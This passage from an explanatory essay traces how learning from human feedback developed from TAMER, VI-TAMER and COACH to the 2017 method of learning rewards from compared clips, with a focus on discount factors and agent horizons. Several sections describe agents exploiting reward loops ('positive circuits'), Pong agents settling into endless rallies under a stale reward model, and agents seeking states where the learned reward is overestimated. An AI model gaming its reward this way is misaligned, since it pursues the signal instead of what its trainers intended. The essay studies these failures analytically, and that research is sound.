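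The article presents these results as a justification for the short-sightedness of earlier projects. They justify it well for episodic tasks, but four of the seven earlier systems, including Cobot and the prosthesis controller, worked on continuing tasks, where VI-TAMER did equally well at every discount factor below 1. The main argument for short-sighted learning in those four projects is therefore local bias, and the evidence for it comes from a small maze and a simulated car.

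### Feedback as comment

Positive circuits show that people don't give reward in the way a far-sighted agent needs. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) investigated whether trainers expect a learner to treat a reward as something to collect, like food, or as a comment meaning "that was the right thing to do". Ho and colleagues point out that these interpretations lead to different behaviour only if the learner cares about future feedback.

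Ho and colleagues asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Each dog made a single move, and the person responded on a scale from −1, a mild shock, to +1, a few treats. From these responses, the researchers calculated what a dog would receive for walking up the path and returning through the garden to its starting point. The six moves earned an average total of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people gave responses that created a loop with a positive total.

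Most participants thought that dogs cared about later treats. When asked, 92% said a dog would choose two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing at all. But they didn't take this into account when they gave feedback. About half rewarded any move that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house. Only one participant gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximising dog.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. On the last day the dog walked round the loop, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a net reward, although the rewards for correct steps had shrunk as the dog improved. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later returned to the contrast between the two kinds of feedback in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

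People might give smaller rewards over time because they are tired or because the learner no longer needs them. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues looked for a difference that tiredness could not explain. In the first version of the paper, from January 2017, people trained a virtual dog over three walks to a goal, giving feedback after every step. Everyone saw the same mediocre third walk, in which the dog avoided the forbidden cells but took a detour. In the first two walks, one group saw the dog go straight through the forbidden cells, another saw the same mediocre walk, and a third saw a perfect one.

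People rated the first step of the third walk on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was +9.8 among those who had seen the dog do worse, −18.3 among those who had seen it do the same, and −10.8 among those who had seen it do better. People rewarded or punished the same action in the same place depending on what the dog usually did. TAMER and VI-TAMER both predict feedback from the state and the action alone, so they cannot represent this dependence and can only adapt to it by giving more weight to recent feedback.

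### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback works like the advantage of an action under the agent's current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, but about −1 once it nearly always takes the best. The advantage of the best action shrinks towards 0 as the agent adopts it, which fits the way trainers' rewards fade.

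The dog study is better evidence that feedback depends on the dog's current policy than that it equals the advantage. In the group that had seen the same mediocre walk each time, the step was what the dog normally did, so its advantage under the dog's policy was about 0. Yet those people punished it quite strongly. They seem to have compared the dog's behavior with the best possible walk as well as with its own habits.

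The algorithm built on this idea is COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic learns a value function and uses it to estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH drops the critic and lets the trainer do its job. After feedback $f$ on action $a$ in state $s$, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

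$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of taking the action. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by the probability keeps common actions from gaining just because the agent takes them more often.

If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, these changes steadily increase the agent's expected discounted return until it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The basic rule includes no prediction of later feedback, so any looking ahead is up to the trainer. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central insight of this line of work is that human feedback is not a reward in the usual reinforcement-learning sense.

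For real-time use, MacGlashan and colleagues added eligibility traces, which spread feedback over earlier actions. An action $k$ steps back gets a share proportional to $\lambda^k$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. This has the same effect on learning as discounting later feedback by $\lambda^k$. On a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, ordinary rewards and punishments used $\lambda = 0.95$, a horizon of about two-thirds of a second. The trainer could make a reward reach further back by pressing a special button worth +4, which used $\lambda = 0.9999$, a horizon of about five and a half minutes.

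The conference version of the paper adds a simulated comparison in a small grid world. MacGlashan and colleagues ran three learning algorithms with three kinds of computer-generated feedback, 99 times for each combination.

| Feedback | Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.99$ | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 at the goal, −1 in forbidden cells, otherwise 0 | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Did poorly without traces, reasonably well with $\lambda = 0.9$ |
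| The same, plus +1 for every correct action | Failed | Did best, by a little | Did well |
| Advantage under the agent's current policy | Mostly struggled; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Q-learning failed in the middle row because of the same positive circuits problem. The agent earned 1 for stepping forward and 0 for stepping back, so going back and forth was worth about 50, while the shortest safe route to the goal was worth only about 12.

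MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball. COACH learned each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only three, and it tended to forget old behaviour while learning something new. In one case, the trainer had taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rapid rewards. A single later reward for staying still made the robot drive off, because TAMER treated the weaker reward as a correction and lowered its prediction for staying below its prediction for moving. In COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how COACH worked, so the robot results are little evidence of how well an untrained person could use it.

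These comparisons did not include VI-TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues noted that it needs a model of the environment and special treatment of the end of a task. Their results are therefore evidence against far-sighted learning when reaching the goal ends the episode, but they did not test the continuing version, in which Knox and Stone had made far-sighted learning work.

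## The 2017 method: learning reward from compared clips

A person who gives live reward has to watch the agent while it learns. This is practical when learning takes minutes, but not for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent the policy and the values and needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind therefore set out to cut the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude. People compared clips from only a small part of the agent's experience, and the reward model fitted to their answers supplied the reward for all of it.

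Before the 2017 method, TAMER and VI-TAMER already had learned reward models, and other work had already used comparisons. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had an expert rank each new demonstration by the agent against the best one so far, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn mountain car and a simulated cancer treatment. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used a computer program as the expert to compare pairs of trajectory snippets that started from the same state.

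Christiano and colleagues say they follow Akrour's basic approach and Wilson's way of asking for human feedback, and they describe their main contribution as scale. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) also places the paper among works that extended older preference methods to deep reinforcement learning. Neither of the older systems ran a discounted learning algorithm on the human's answers, so neither had a counterpart to the low discount factors of the live-reward projects. Akrour's searched directly for policies whose whole demonstrations would rank highly, and Wilson's tried to infer the policy the expert had in mind.

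### Three processes

The method runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the current model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows each pair to a person, who chooses the better clip.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model $\hat r(o,a)$ to fit the choices. Here $o$ is what the agent observes, such as the last four frames of a game, and $a$ is its action.

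No process waits for another, so the agent keeps practising while the person is thinking or asleep. By contrast, a robot trained with COACH learned only while its trainer was giving feedback.

A clip lasts 1.5 seconds in the simulated robot tasks and 1.7 seconds in the Atari games. The person can choose either clip, call the pair a tie or answer "can't tell". The program discards pairs marked "can't tell". Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per pair.

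The program requests comparisons often at first and less often as training goes on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show an agent that has not yet learned anything. The requests continue throughout training because a better agent gets into situations that the earlier clips did not show. In the Atari games, the reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones carry enough weight.

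### From choices to rewards

A choice between two clips has to become a number for every step. The method does this with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise contests into scores. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the predicted rewards added up over each clip, known as the partial returns. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp R_1}{\exp R_1 + \exp R_2} \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^i, a_t^i)$$

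The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 depends only on the difference between the two totals. It is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if clip 1 is ahead by 1, and 88% if clip 1 is ahead by 2. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Because people make some mistakes even on easy pairs, Christiano and colleagues also assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability below 95% however large the gap is.

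Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the person made:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

The pair $\mu(1), \mu(2)$ records the answer. It is 1, 0 if the person chose clip 1, and 0.5, 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the person chooses clip 1, but the model had predicted a total reward for it that was 1 lower than clip 2's, which made that choice 27% likely. Ignoring the allowance for random answers, the loss from this pair is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.3$. Its derivative with respect to the predicted reward is $-0.73$ at every step of clip 1 and $+0.73$ at every step of clip 2. Training therefore raises the predicted reward equally at all 25 steps of a chosen Atari clip, because the person's answer doesn't show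 which steps mattered. The model can only learn that from many pairs. If people keep choosing clips with an exploding enemy ship, and everything else in those clips appears just as often in rejected ones, the model learns to assign the reward to the explosion.

TAMER had to estimate which action a late key press referred to. In the 2017 method, the person judges a finished recording, so reaction time no longer matters, but the model must divide the credit across a whole clip.

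The sum inside the clip has no discount. A footnote says this treats the person as indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and that adding a discount, or estimating the person's own, would also have been reasonable. A discount would have made little difference in clips this short. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last of 25 steps still has 79% of the weight of the first.

### The missing zero point

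Adding the same number $c$ to every predicted reward raises both clips' totals by $kc$, because both clips are $k$ steps long, so the predicted probabilities do not change. Comparisons can therefore show that one step is better than another, but not whether an ordinary step deserves a positive or a negative reward. Christiano and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by shifting the predictions to an average of zero. They also rescale them to a fixed spread, which is 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games.

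Comparing clips removes one problem for far-sighted learners, which is reward positivity, the tendency of human trainers to give more positive than negative reward. A person comparing clips cannot introduce this bias, because each choice pushes one clip's estimated reward up and the other's down by the same amount.

Positive circuits can still occur, because anything better than average earns a positive reward when the average is zero. Whether they keep the agent from finishing its task depends on what happens when the task ends.

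### Removing the episode endings

Many standard environments end an episode when the agent fails, such as when a simulated walking robot falls over or the player runs out of lives in an Atari game. Christiano and colleagues removed all endings whose timing depended on the agent's behaviour. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they still reset the game but did not tell the agent, "effectively converting the environment into a single continuous episode".

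"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" explains that episode endings give away information about the task even when the agent cannot see the reward. An agent that earns a little reward at every step will learn to stay upright because falling ends the episode and stops the reward, even if no human has told it that falling is bad. Human feedback was meant to be the agent's only guidance, so that the experiment would measure what the feedback had taught.

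The missing zero point makes the problem worse. Suppose a robot task ends when the robot falls, and every step upright earns a predicted reward of $+0.1$. At $\gamma = 0.995$, staying up forever is worth $0.1/0.005 = 20$ and falling is worth 0. No comparison could rule out a reward that is 0.2 lower at every step. With that reward, staying up forever is worth $-20$, so the robot does best by falling at once. If the task never ended, the shift would not change which behavior is best, as in the continuing version of the corridor.

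Knox and Stone had made their maze task continuing because of reward positivity. The 2017 team chose a similar design to solve a different problem, so its results come from the setting in which far-sighted learning from human feedback had already worked.

### How far ahead the agents looked

Once the model supplies a reward at every step, any standard algorithm can do the rest. Because the model keeps changing, Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and had coped well with shifting rewards before. For the Atari games they used advantage actor-critic, or A2C. It runs 16 copies of the game at once and updates the policy after every five steps. For the first of the five, the estimated advantage is

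$$\hat A_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \hat r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^4 \hat r_{t+4} + \gamma^5 V(o_{t+5}) - V(o_t)$$

where $V$ is the critic, a network that learns to predict the discounted total of rewards to come. A reward 50 steps away can influence the current action only through the critic. COACH had left that work to the trainer.

For the robots, the researchers used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. They reused parameter settings that had worked well on ordinary tasks, including the discount factors, and adjusted only the bonus that keeps actions varied.

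The discount factors were 0.99 for Atari and 0.995 for the robots. A 1.5-second robot clip contains 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task, so the same $\gamma$ gives different horizons in seconds.

| Task | $\gamma$ | Steps per second | Horizon in steps | Horizon in seconds | Horizon in clips | Weight of a reward one second later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 0.99 | 15 | 100 | 6.7 | 4 | 0.86 |
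| Robot task with the shortest steps | 0.995 | 40 | 200 | 5 | 3.3 | 0.82 |
| Robot task with the longest steps | 0.995 | 10 | 200 | 20 | 13.3 | 0.95 |

These horizons span many steps but little time. By comparison, VI-TAMER's horizon in the maze was 80 seconds with the same $\gamma$ as the Atari agents. For an Atari agent, a reward half a minute away has only about 1% of the weight of an immediate one, so these agents were not learning long-term strategy from human feedback.

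The agent's horizon had grown relative to what the person judged. A TAMER agent used the person's judgement of an action as the action's full value, without adding later rewards. The 2017 agents added up predicted rewards over a period several times longer than any clip the person saw, and gave some weight to rewards well beyond that.

### Instructions to the raters

The instructions called for short-sighted labels, which suit an optimiser that accounts for long-term reward. Raters had to pick the clip in which better things happened and "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". Atari raters also had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so they were not meant to favour a clip for showing a more advanced level or more lives left.

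The rule applied even when the agent died. Raters were to judge a clip as definitely bad if the agent died during it, but to treat the clip as average play if the agent had died just before it began. A person thinking about longer-term consequences would mark down both clips. Under the formula, only the first clip contains the bad event, and the learning algorithm has to connect that event to the mistakes that led to it.

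Knox and Stone's TAMER trainers judged whether a move was a good choice, while the 2017 raters judged whether the events in a clip were good. Both groups were warned not to judge something before it had happened. Knox and Stone asked the Tetris trainers to tell the player which moves they approved of, and suggested punishing anything that belonged to a bad pattern of play. The mountain-car trainers first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of a near-optimal way to reach the goal.

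The 2017 instructions were not perfectly consistent on this. In the driving game Enduro, raters were supposed to reward passing cars, and they tended to reward any progress towards passing one. For a cart balancing two pendulums, the guide said that if they fell, the cart should try to swing them back up, which asks the rater to give credit for an attempt. The instructions establish what the researchers wanted the labels to mean, and a rater who knows the game will sometimes prefer the clip that is about to go well. (Whether people judge clips by partial return at all became a research question of its own in 2022.)

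### Results

Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a programmed reward, hid it from the agent, and measured afterwards how much of it the agent had earned. They compared training with human choices, with the true reward, and with synthetic choices made by a program that always prefers the clip with more true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were between half as useful and equally useful as synthetic ones, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where human comparisons were more useful, apparently because the raters had been asked to prefer a robot standing upright. But the human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight tasks.

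With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward, which surprised the team. They suggest that the learned model gives positive reward to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. Spreading credit evenly across a clip would have this effect, since the steps just before a good event also get credit when the clip is preferred. The program that chose between clips only added up their rewards and did not look ahead, so fitting the reward model can itself introduce a little foresight, up to the length of a clip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) mentions something similar in the Atari agents, whose predicted reward in Breakout and Pong seemed to anticipate points, though this observation is based on only a few recordings.

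Results on seven Atari games were mixed. Each run with human feedback used 5,500 comparisons covering 275,000 steps of play, about half a percent of the 50 million steps the agents trained for.

- With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with synthetic labels got near that level but learned more slowly.
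- On Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it, though they improved a lot.
- Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer.
- On Qbert, agents with human labels could not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.
- On Enduro, human labels beat training on the true reward with a comparable algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely passes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from, and the raters' habit of rewarding progress helped.

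In DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly that the system "failed to work at all" on a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout.

The Enduro result does not fully fit the description of short-sighted labels and a far-sighted optimiser. With a horizon of about seven seconds, the algorithm could not learn to pass cars from rare successes. It did better when people gave credit for the intermediate steps, as TAMER's trainers had always had to do.

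The team also taught behaviours for which no programmed reward existed. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do backflips in a row, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI, the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but the result was less elegant. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so these results are weaker evidence about untrained raters.

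The team estimated that 5,000 labels cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for an Atari run cost about \$25, so human time was no longer the overwhelming expense.

All the agents in these comparisons were far-sighted. The team did not run the method with $\gamma = 0$ or any of the intermediate values that Knox and Stone tried. The results show that a far-sighted agent can learn from a reward model fitted to comparisons, but they do not measure how much the higher discount factor contributed. Like the myopic learner in the corridor, an agent with $\gamma = 0$ would presumably have done badly with such labels, except where the reward model had already spread credit to earlier steps.

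### Clips or single frames

Two of the team's ablations, tests that remove or change one part of the method, concern time. In the first, run only on the robot tasks, they replaced the clips with single frames. Performance dropped sharply, and they estimated that getting the same results with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons.

Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their effort understanding what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length, and the team tried to use the shortest clips for which this held. They therefore chose clip length to make efficient use of raters' time, independently of the agent's horizon.

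The trade-off remains in recent work. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes comparisons of single states as easy to collect and rich in training signal, but it also extends its method to whole trajectories for people who prefer to rank those.

### Endless rallies in Pong

In the second test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training and did not update the reward model after that. Agents did poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

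The paper's explanation is that the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player often misses the ball and seldom scores, so a model trained on its play would learn much more about losing points than about winning them. Leike and colleagues add that a reward model without fresh feedback may overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, in which case the agent learns to seek them out.

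These rallies look like the positive circuits in Knox and Stone's maze, and a far-sighted agent is well suited to exploiting both. But the maze trainers had rewarded the loop, while in Pong the reward model lacked data about the alternative to rallying. Making the task continuing could not help, since the Pong task was already continuing. Continuing to ask people for comparisons during training did help.

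Even then, the clips limit what a rater can correct, because they can't show a fault that is visible only over a longer stretch. In a 1.7-second clip, a rally that has gone on for ten minutes looks the same as one that has just started. The rater can discourage the long rally only when the other clip shows a point being won, and then only by teaching the model that winning a point is worth more than rallying.

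Later experiments suggest that even a reward model with continuing feedback may have learned less about the goal than the agent's success implies. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model using a close variant of the 2017 method with synthetic labels, then froze it and used it to train new agents from scratch. In a simulated running task, giving the original agent more practice between comparisons improved that agent but made the new ones worse. With more practice, most clips showed good running, and the team hypothesises that the model had learned too little about the clumsy behaviour every new agent starts with.

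In a small two-room world, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room, some of the new agents earned almost nothing because the model predicted spuriously high rewards in the room the clips had rarely shown. Averaging five models fixed this. The 2017 method already averaged three, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons, and used their disagreements to decide which clips to show. (On some tasks, picking clips at random worked better.)

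McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward model can't train a new agent, the method has really learned a policy rather than a reward. This matters because the main promise of far-sighted learning was that the agent could learn what the person wanted and work out for itself how to achieve it. However, their environments were simple, and in the two-room kind, extra practice did not make the failures noticeably worse.

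### TAMER, VI-TAMER and the 2017 method

Knox and Stone published steps for turning Sarsa, a standard far-sighted algorithm, into TAMER. The first step sets $\gamma$ to 0, and a later one replaces the environment's reward with the human signal. The 2017 method also replaces the environment's reward, in its case with a model's predictions, but keeps the discount factor that people already used with the underlying algorithm. VI-TAMER had earlier combined a reward model with a far-sighted algorithm, but only in a small maze, whereas the 2017 method could learn from the pixels of a video game.

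| | TAMER (2009) | VI-TAMER (2012–2013) | The 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Key presses worth +1 or −1 while the agent acts | The same | A choice between two recorded clips, or a tie |
| What the label is taken to mean | A full judgement of a recent action, including its later effects | Reward for a recent action, which the agent adds to later rewards | Evidence about which clip contains more total reward |
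| Learned reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discount factor | 0 | From 0 to 1; 0.99 did well in the continuing maze | 0.99 for Atari, 0.995 for robots |
| Rough horizon | The current action | 80 seconds at 0.99 | About 7 seconds for Atari, 5 to 20 seconds for robots |
| Task framing | Episodic, which makes no difference at $\gamma = 0$ | Episodic at first, then continuing | Endings hidden from the agent in Atari; robot episodes no longer end on failure |
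| Amount of feedback | About 15 minutes for a Tetris agent | At most 450 steps, or 6 minutes, in the continuing maze | 700 comparisons per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game, taking 30 minutes to 5 hours |

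## Whether short-sighted learning was dropped on purpose

Most earlier projects had trained short-sighted agents from human feedback, but Christiano and colleagues trained far-sighted ones. Neither their paper nor the announcements that OpenAI and DeepMind published in June 2017 explains the change.

The team may have considered short-sighted learning and rejected it, or simply kept the discount factors usual in deep reinforcement learning. Or their experiment may have required far-sighted agents, because they wanted to match agents trained on the true score. The last two explanations are compatible, and together they have the most support. The evidence for a deliberate rejection is indirect, and the best of it comes from a paper that half of the team helped write a year later.

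### Settings copied from ordinary reinforcement learning

Christiano and colleagues write that once the reward model supplies the rewards, they are left with "a traditional reinforcement learning problem". The only standard setting they adjusted was TRPO's entropy bonus, which keeps the simulated robots' actions varied. TRPO usually explores enough without much of a bonus because it changes the policy slowly, but they thought this might not hold when the reward keeps changing. So they considered which standard settings a learned reward might upset, but did not include the discount factor among them.

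In the Atari games, they rescaled the predicted rewards so that they could use the same parameters as for the real score. They could have changed the learning rate and the entropy bonus to fit the new rewards instead.

After the paper came out, a reader asked how many of its settings were really necessary, quoting a list that included $\gamma = 0.99$. Christiano answered that if the aim is to take AI that works and make it also do what people want, the settings can come from the original AI. Dario Amodei, another of the paper's authors, added that the team's explicit method was to take a typical reinforcement learning system and add human feedback, mostly without changing the settings. He named the exploration bonus and the reward model's own parameters as exceptions. These replies are the most direct evidence of what the team intended, though neither man singled out the discount factor.

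The discount factors also look inherited. All the robot tasks shared one discount factor, even though this gave them horizons ranging from 5 to 20 seconds. A team choosing a horizon to suit human judgement would more likely have given every task the same horizon, measured in seconds or clips.

The team's ablations also fit this explanation. They all change how the reward model gets its data or learns from it, for example by using one reward model instead of three, or true totals instead of comparisons. The team tested what they had added to reinforcement learning, and the discount factor was already part of it.

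### Matching agents trained on the true score

In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues aimed to do "nearly as well" as reinforcement learning with the real reward, without letting the agent see that reward. For a fair test, both agents have to learn in the same way. If the team had lowered $\gamma$ only for the agents trained on comparisons, a worse score could have come from either the feedback or the shorter horizon.

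"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also defines success in terms of totals. If a person always prefers the clip with more of some reward $r$, then the agent ought to earn a high total of $r$. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ can't aim for a high total. Suppose a shot in BeamRider takes one second, or 15 steps, to reach an enemy ship, and the reward comes when it hits. The short-sighted agent gets no credit for firing, so it can't learn to fire unless the reward model already assigns some of the reward to the shot. At $\gamma = 0.99$, firing gets credit for 86% of the reward.

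This explains why the benchmark agents had to be far-sighted, but the team also used the same parameters to teach behaviours that had no true score, such as the backflip. Inherited settings explain why the agents were far-sighted in both sets of experiments, and the comparison with true-score agents gave the team little reason to reconsider those settings.

How the team handled episode endings suggests that they took a far-sighted agent for granted. They hid the endings because an agent could otherwise learn to stay alive just from death stopping its rewards. But an agent with $\gamma = 0$ ignores later rewards, so it would learn nothing from their stopping. The paper describes the problem without mentioning that it arises only when $\gamma$ is above 0.

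### What the team wrote about earlier work

Christiano and colleagues knew the earlier research on human feedback. They cite Knox's 2012 doctoral thesis and the 2013 paper by Knox and Stone whose title begins "Learning non-myopically" as sources on TAMER, and remark only that TAMER also learned a reward function but in "much simpler settings", where an agent could learn the desired policy fairly quickly. They don't mention that TAMER used $\gamma = 0$ or that the 2013 paper was mainly about the choice of $\gamma$. They objected to COACH and the prosthesis controller because those systems learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which would take far too much human time.

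These citations fit more than one explanation. A careful reader of the 2013 paper would have learned that $\gamma = 0.99$ worked well once the maze became a continuing task, and might have seen no reason to avoid it. Someone who cited the paper only for completeness would have used 0.99 as well. Someone on the team very likely noticed the issue, since it is in the paper's title, but the team may not have decided what to do about it.

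The paper explicitly discusses whether to discount only in its footnote about adding up rewards within a clip, which concerns how to predict a person's choice between clips, not whether learning should be short-sighted. Suppose two 25-step Atari clips each contain one event worth 1, at the first step of one clip and the last step of the other. Without a discount, the model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the totals are 1 and 0.79, and the model predicts a 55% chance that the person chooses the clip with the earlier event.

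Both versions produce a reward for each step, and the team still has to choose how far ahead the agent looks. They could have fitted the rewards without a discount and then trained an agent with $\gamma = 0$, or discounted heavily within the clip and trained an agent with $\gamma = 0.995$. The footnote shows that they considered how people weigh events a second or two apart, but it doesn't explain why they chose the agent's horizon.

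### Who works out which actions matter

The instructions to judge only the events in a clip are the best evidence in the paper that short-sighted learning was dropped on purpose. Under these instructions, the algorithm had to learn which actions led to good events, so the instructions would have been a mistake with $\gamma = 0$.

Christiano and colleagues' first requirement was a method for tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. TAMER's trainers didn't have to demonstrate the task either. In the abstract of the conference version, Christiano and colleagues add that their approach "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it". TAMER does not separate the two, because its reward model already determines the agent's behaviour.

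The two announcements describe the raters' job differently from the instructions. According to Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, the person chose the clip that "best shows steps towards fulfilling the desired goal". OpenAI wrote that the person decided which clip was "closest to fulfilling its goal". A rater who followed either description would judge progress, which is closer to value than to reward. The announcements were for a general audience and may just be loosely worded. Still, a team that had deliberately moved the job of looking ahead from the person to the algorithm might have described the choice more carefully.

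A coherent design is also weak evidence that anyone rejected short-sighted learning on purpose. Ordinary reinforcement learning learns from rewards, so a team that started from it would naturally ask people for judgements that work as rewards. The team's instructions to those people would look much the same whether or not it had discussed TAMER's discount factor.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues against TAMER's kind of feedback because it leaves credit assignment to the user. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which past actions led to an outcome, such as which moves won a game of Go. The paper classifies TAMER as learning from feedback about value, and COACH as learning from feedback about advantage. To give either kind of feedback, the user has to know roughly how to do the task well, so an agent that follows it typically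 won't become much better than people. With a reward model, the user only has to evaluate outcomes, and the agent does the credit assignment.

Their example of what they want to preserve is AlphaGo's move 37, which no human would have recommended but which turned the game in the program's favour. A trainer who rated each move as it was played would probably have given this one a low rating, while a person who judged only who won would have rewarded the game that contained it.

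The argument depends on Leike and colleagues' stated assumption that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They also give difficult cases, such as putting a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects take a long time to appear. They suggest that agents trained on simpler tasks could help people judge these. In the same paper, they list the planning horizon, along with model size and training length, among the levers that can raise or limit an agent's performance. They write that a more capable agent may be more likely to surprise its users but may also be better at avoiding unsafe states.

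This is a good reason to combine a far-sighted agent with judgements about outcomes. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on both papers, so some of the 2017 team may well have thought this way earlier. But Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown did not co-write the 2018 paper, which argues for reward modelling in general and doesn't explain how the 2017 team chose its settings. Its argument may also have been found after the method worked, as often happens in research.

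### How the 2017 design weakens positive circuits

The 2017 team used comparisons, centred the rewards on zero and hid the episode endings. A team worried about positive circuits would have had good reason to do all three, but the 2017 team gave other reasons.

In the corridor, adding a constant to every reward changed the best policy only when the task ended at the goal. In general, a constant $c$ adds $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ to the return from a task that lasts $T$ steps, so it can change the best policy only if the agent's behaviour affects $T$. With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that finishes in 10 steps gains 0.96, one that takes 100 steps gains 6.3, and one that never finishes gains 10. These differences disappear if the task always lasts a fixed number of steps or never ends.

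| When the task ends | Gain in return from the constant | Can the constant change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent succeeds or fails | $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, where $T$ depends on the policy | Yes, if $\gamma$ is above 0 |
| After a fixed number of steps | $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, with the same $T$ for every policy | No |
| Never | $c/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, if $\gamma$ is below 1 | No |

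At $\gamma = 0$ the gain is $c$ regardless of the task's length, so TAMER agents never had this problem. Christiano and colleagues avoided it without lowering $\gamma$, because their robot episodes all had a fixed length and their Atari games seemed endless to the agent. But they said they did this to keep episode endings from revealing the task.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" uses comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. In the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to synthetic comparisons also did much better than one fitted to the true total reward of each clip, probably because those totals varied so much in size. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The paper does not mention that comparisons also remove reward positivity.

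The 2017 team called centring the rewards on zero "a typical preprocessing step", and especially appropriate because comparisons don't determine the constant added to every reward. Since they had also removed episode endings that depended on behaviour, centring could not change which policy was best. It may still have made learning easier, by making the agent less likely to get stuck in familiar places as aVI-TAMER did. If the average reward is $m$, subtracting it and starting every value at 0 has the same effect in a continuing task as keeping the rewards and starting every value at $m/(1-\gamma)$. This is very close to the remedy Knox and Stone suggested in 2015, which was to start from an estimate of the average reward. The benefit is less certain with a neural network, because training also changes its estimates for places the agent hasn't visited, and the 2017 team did not test for this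 benefit.

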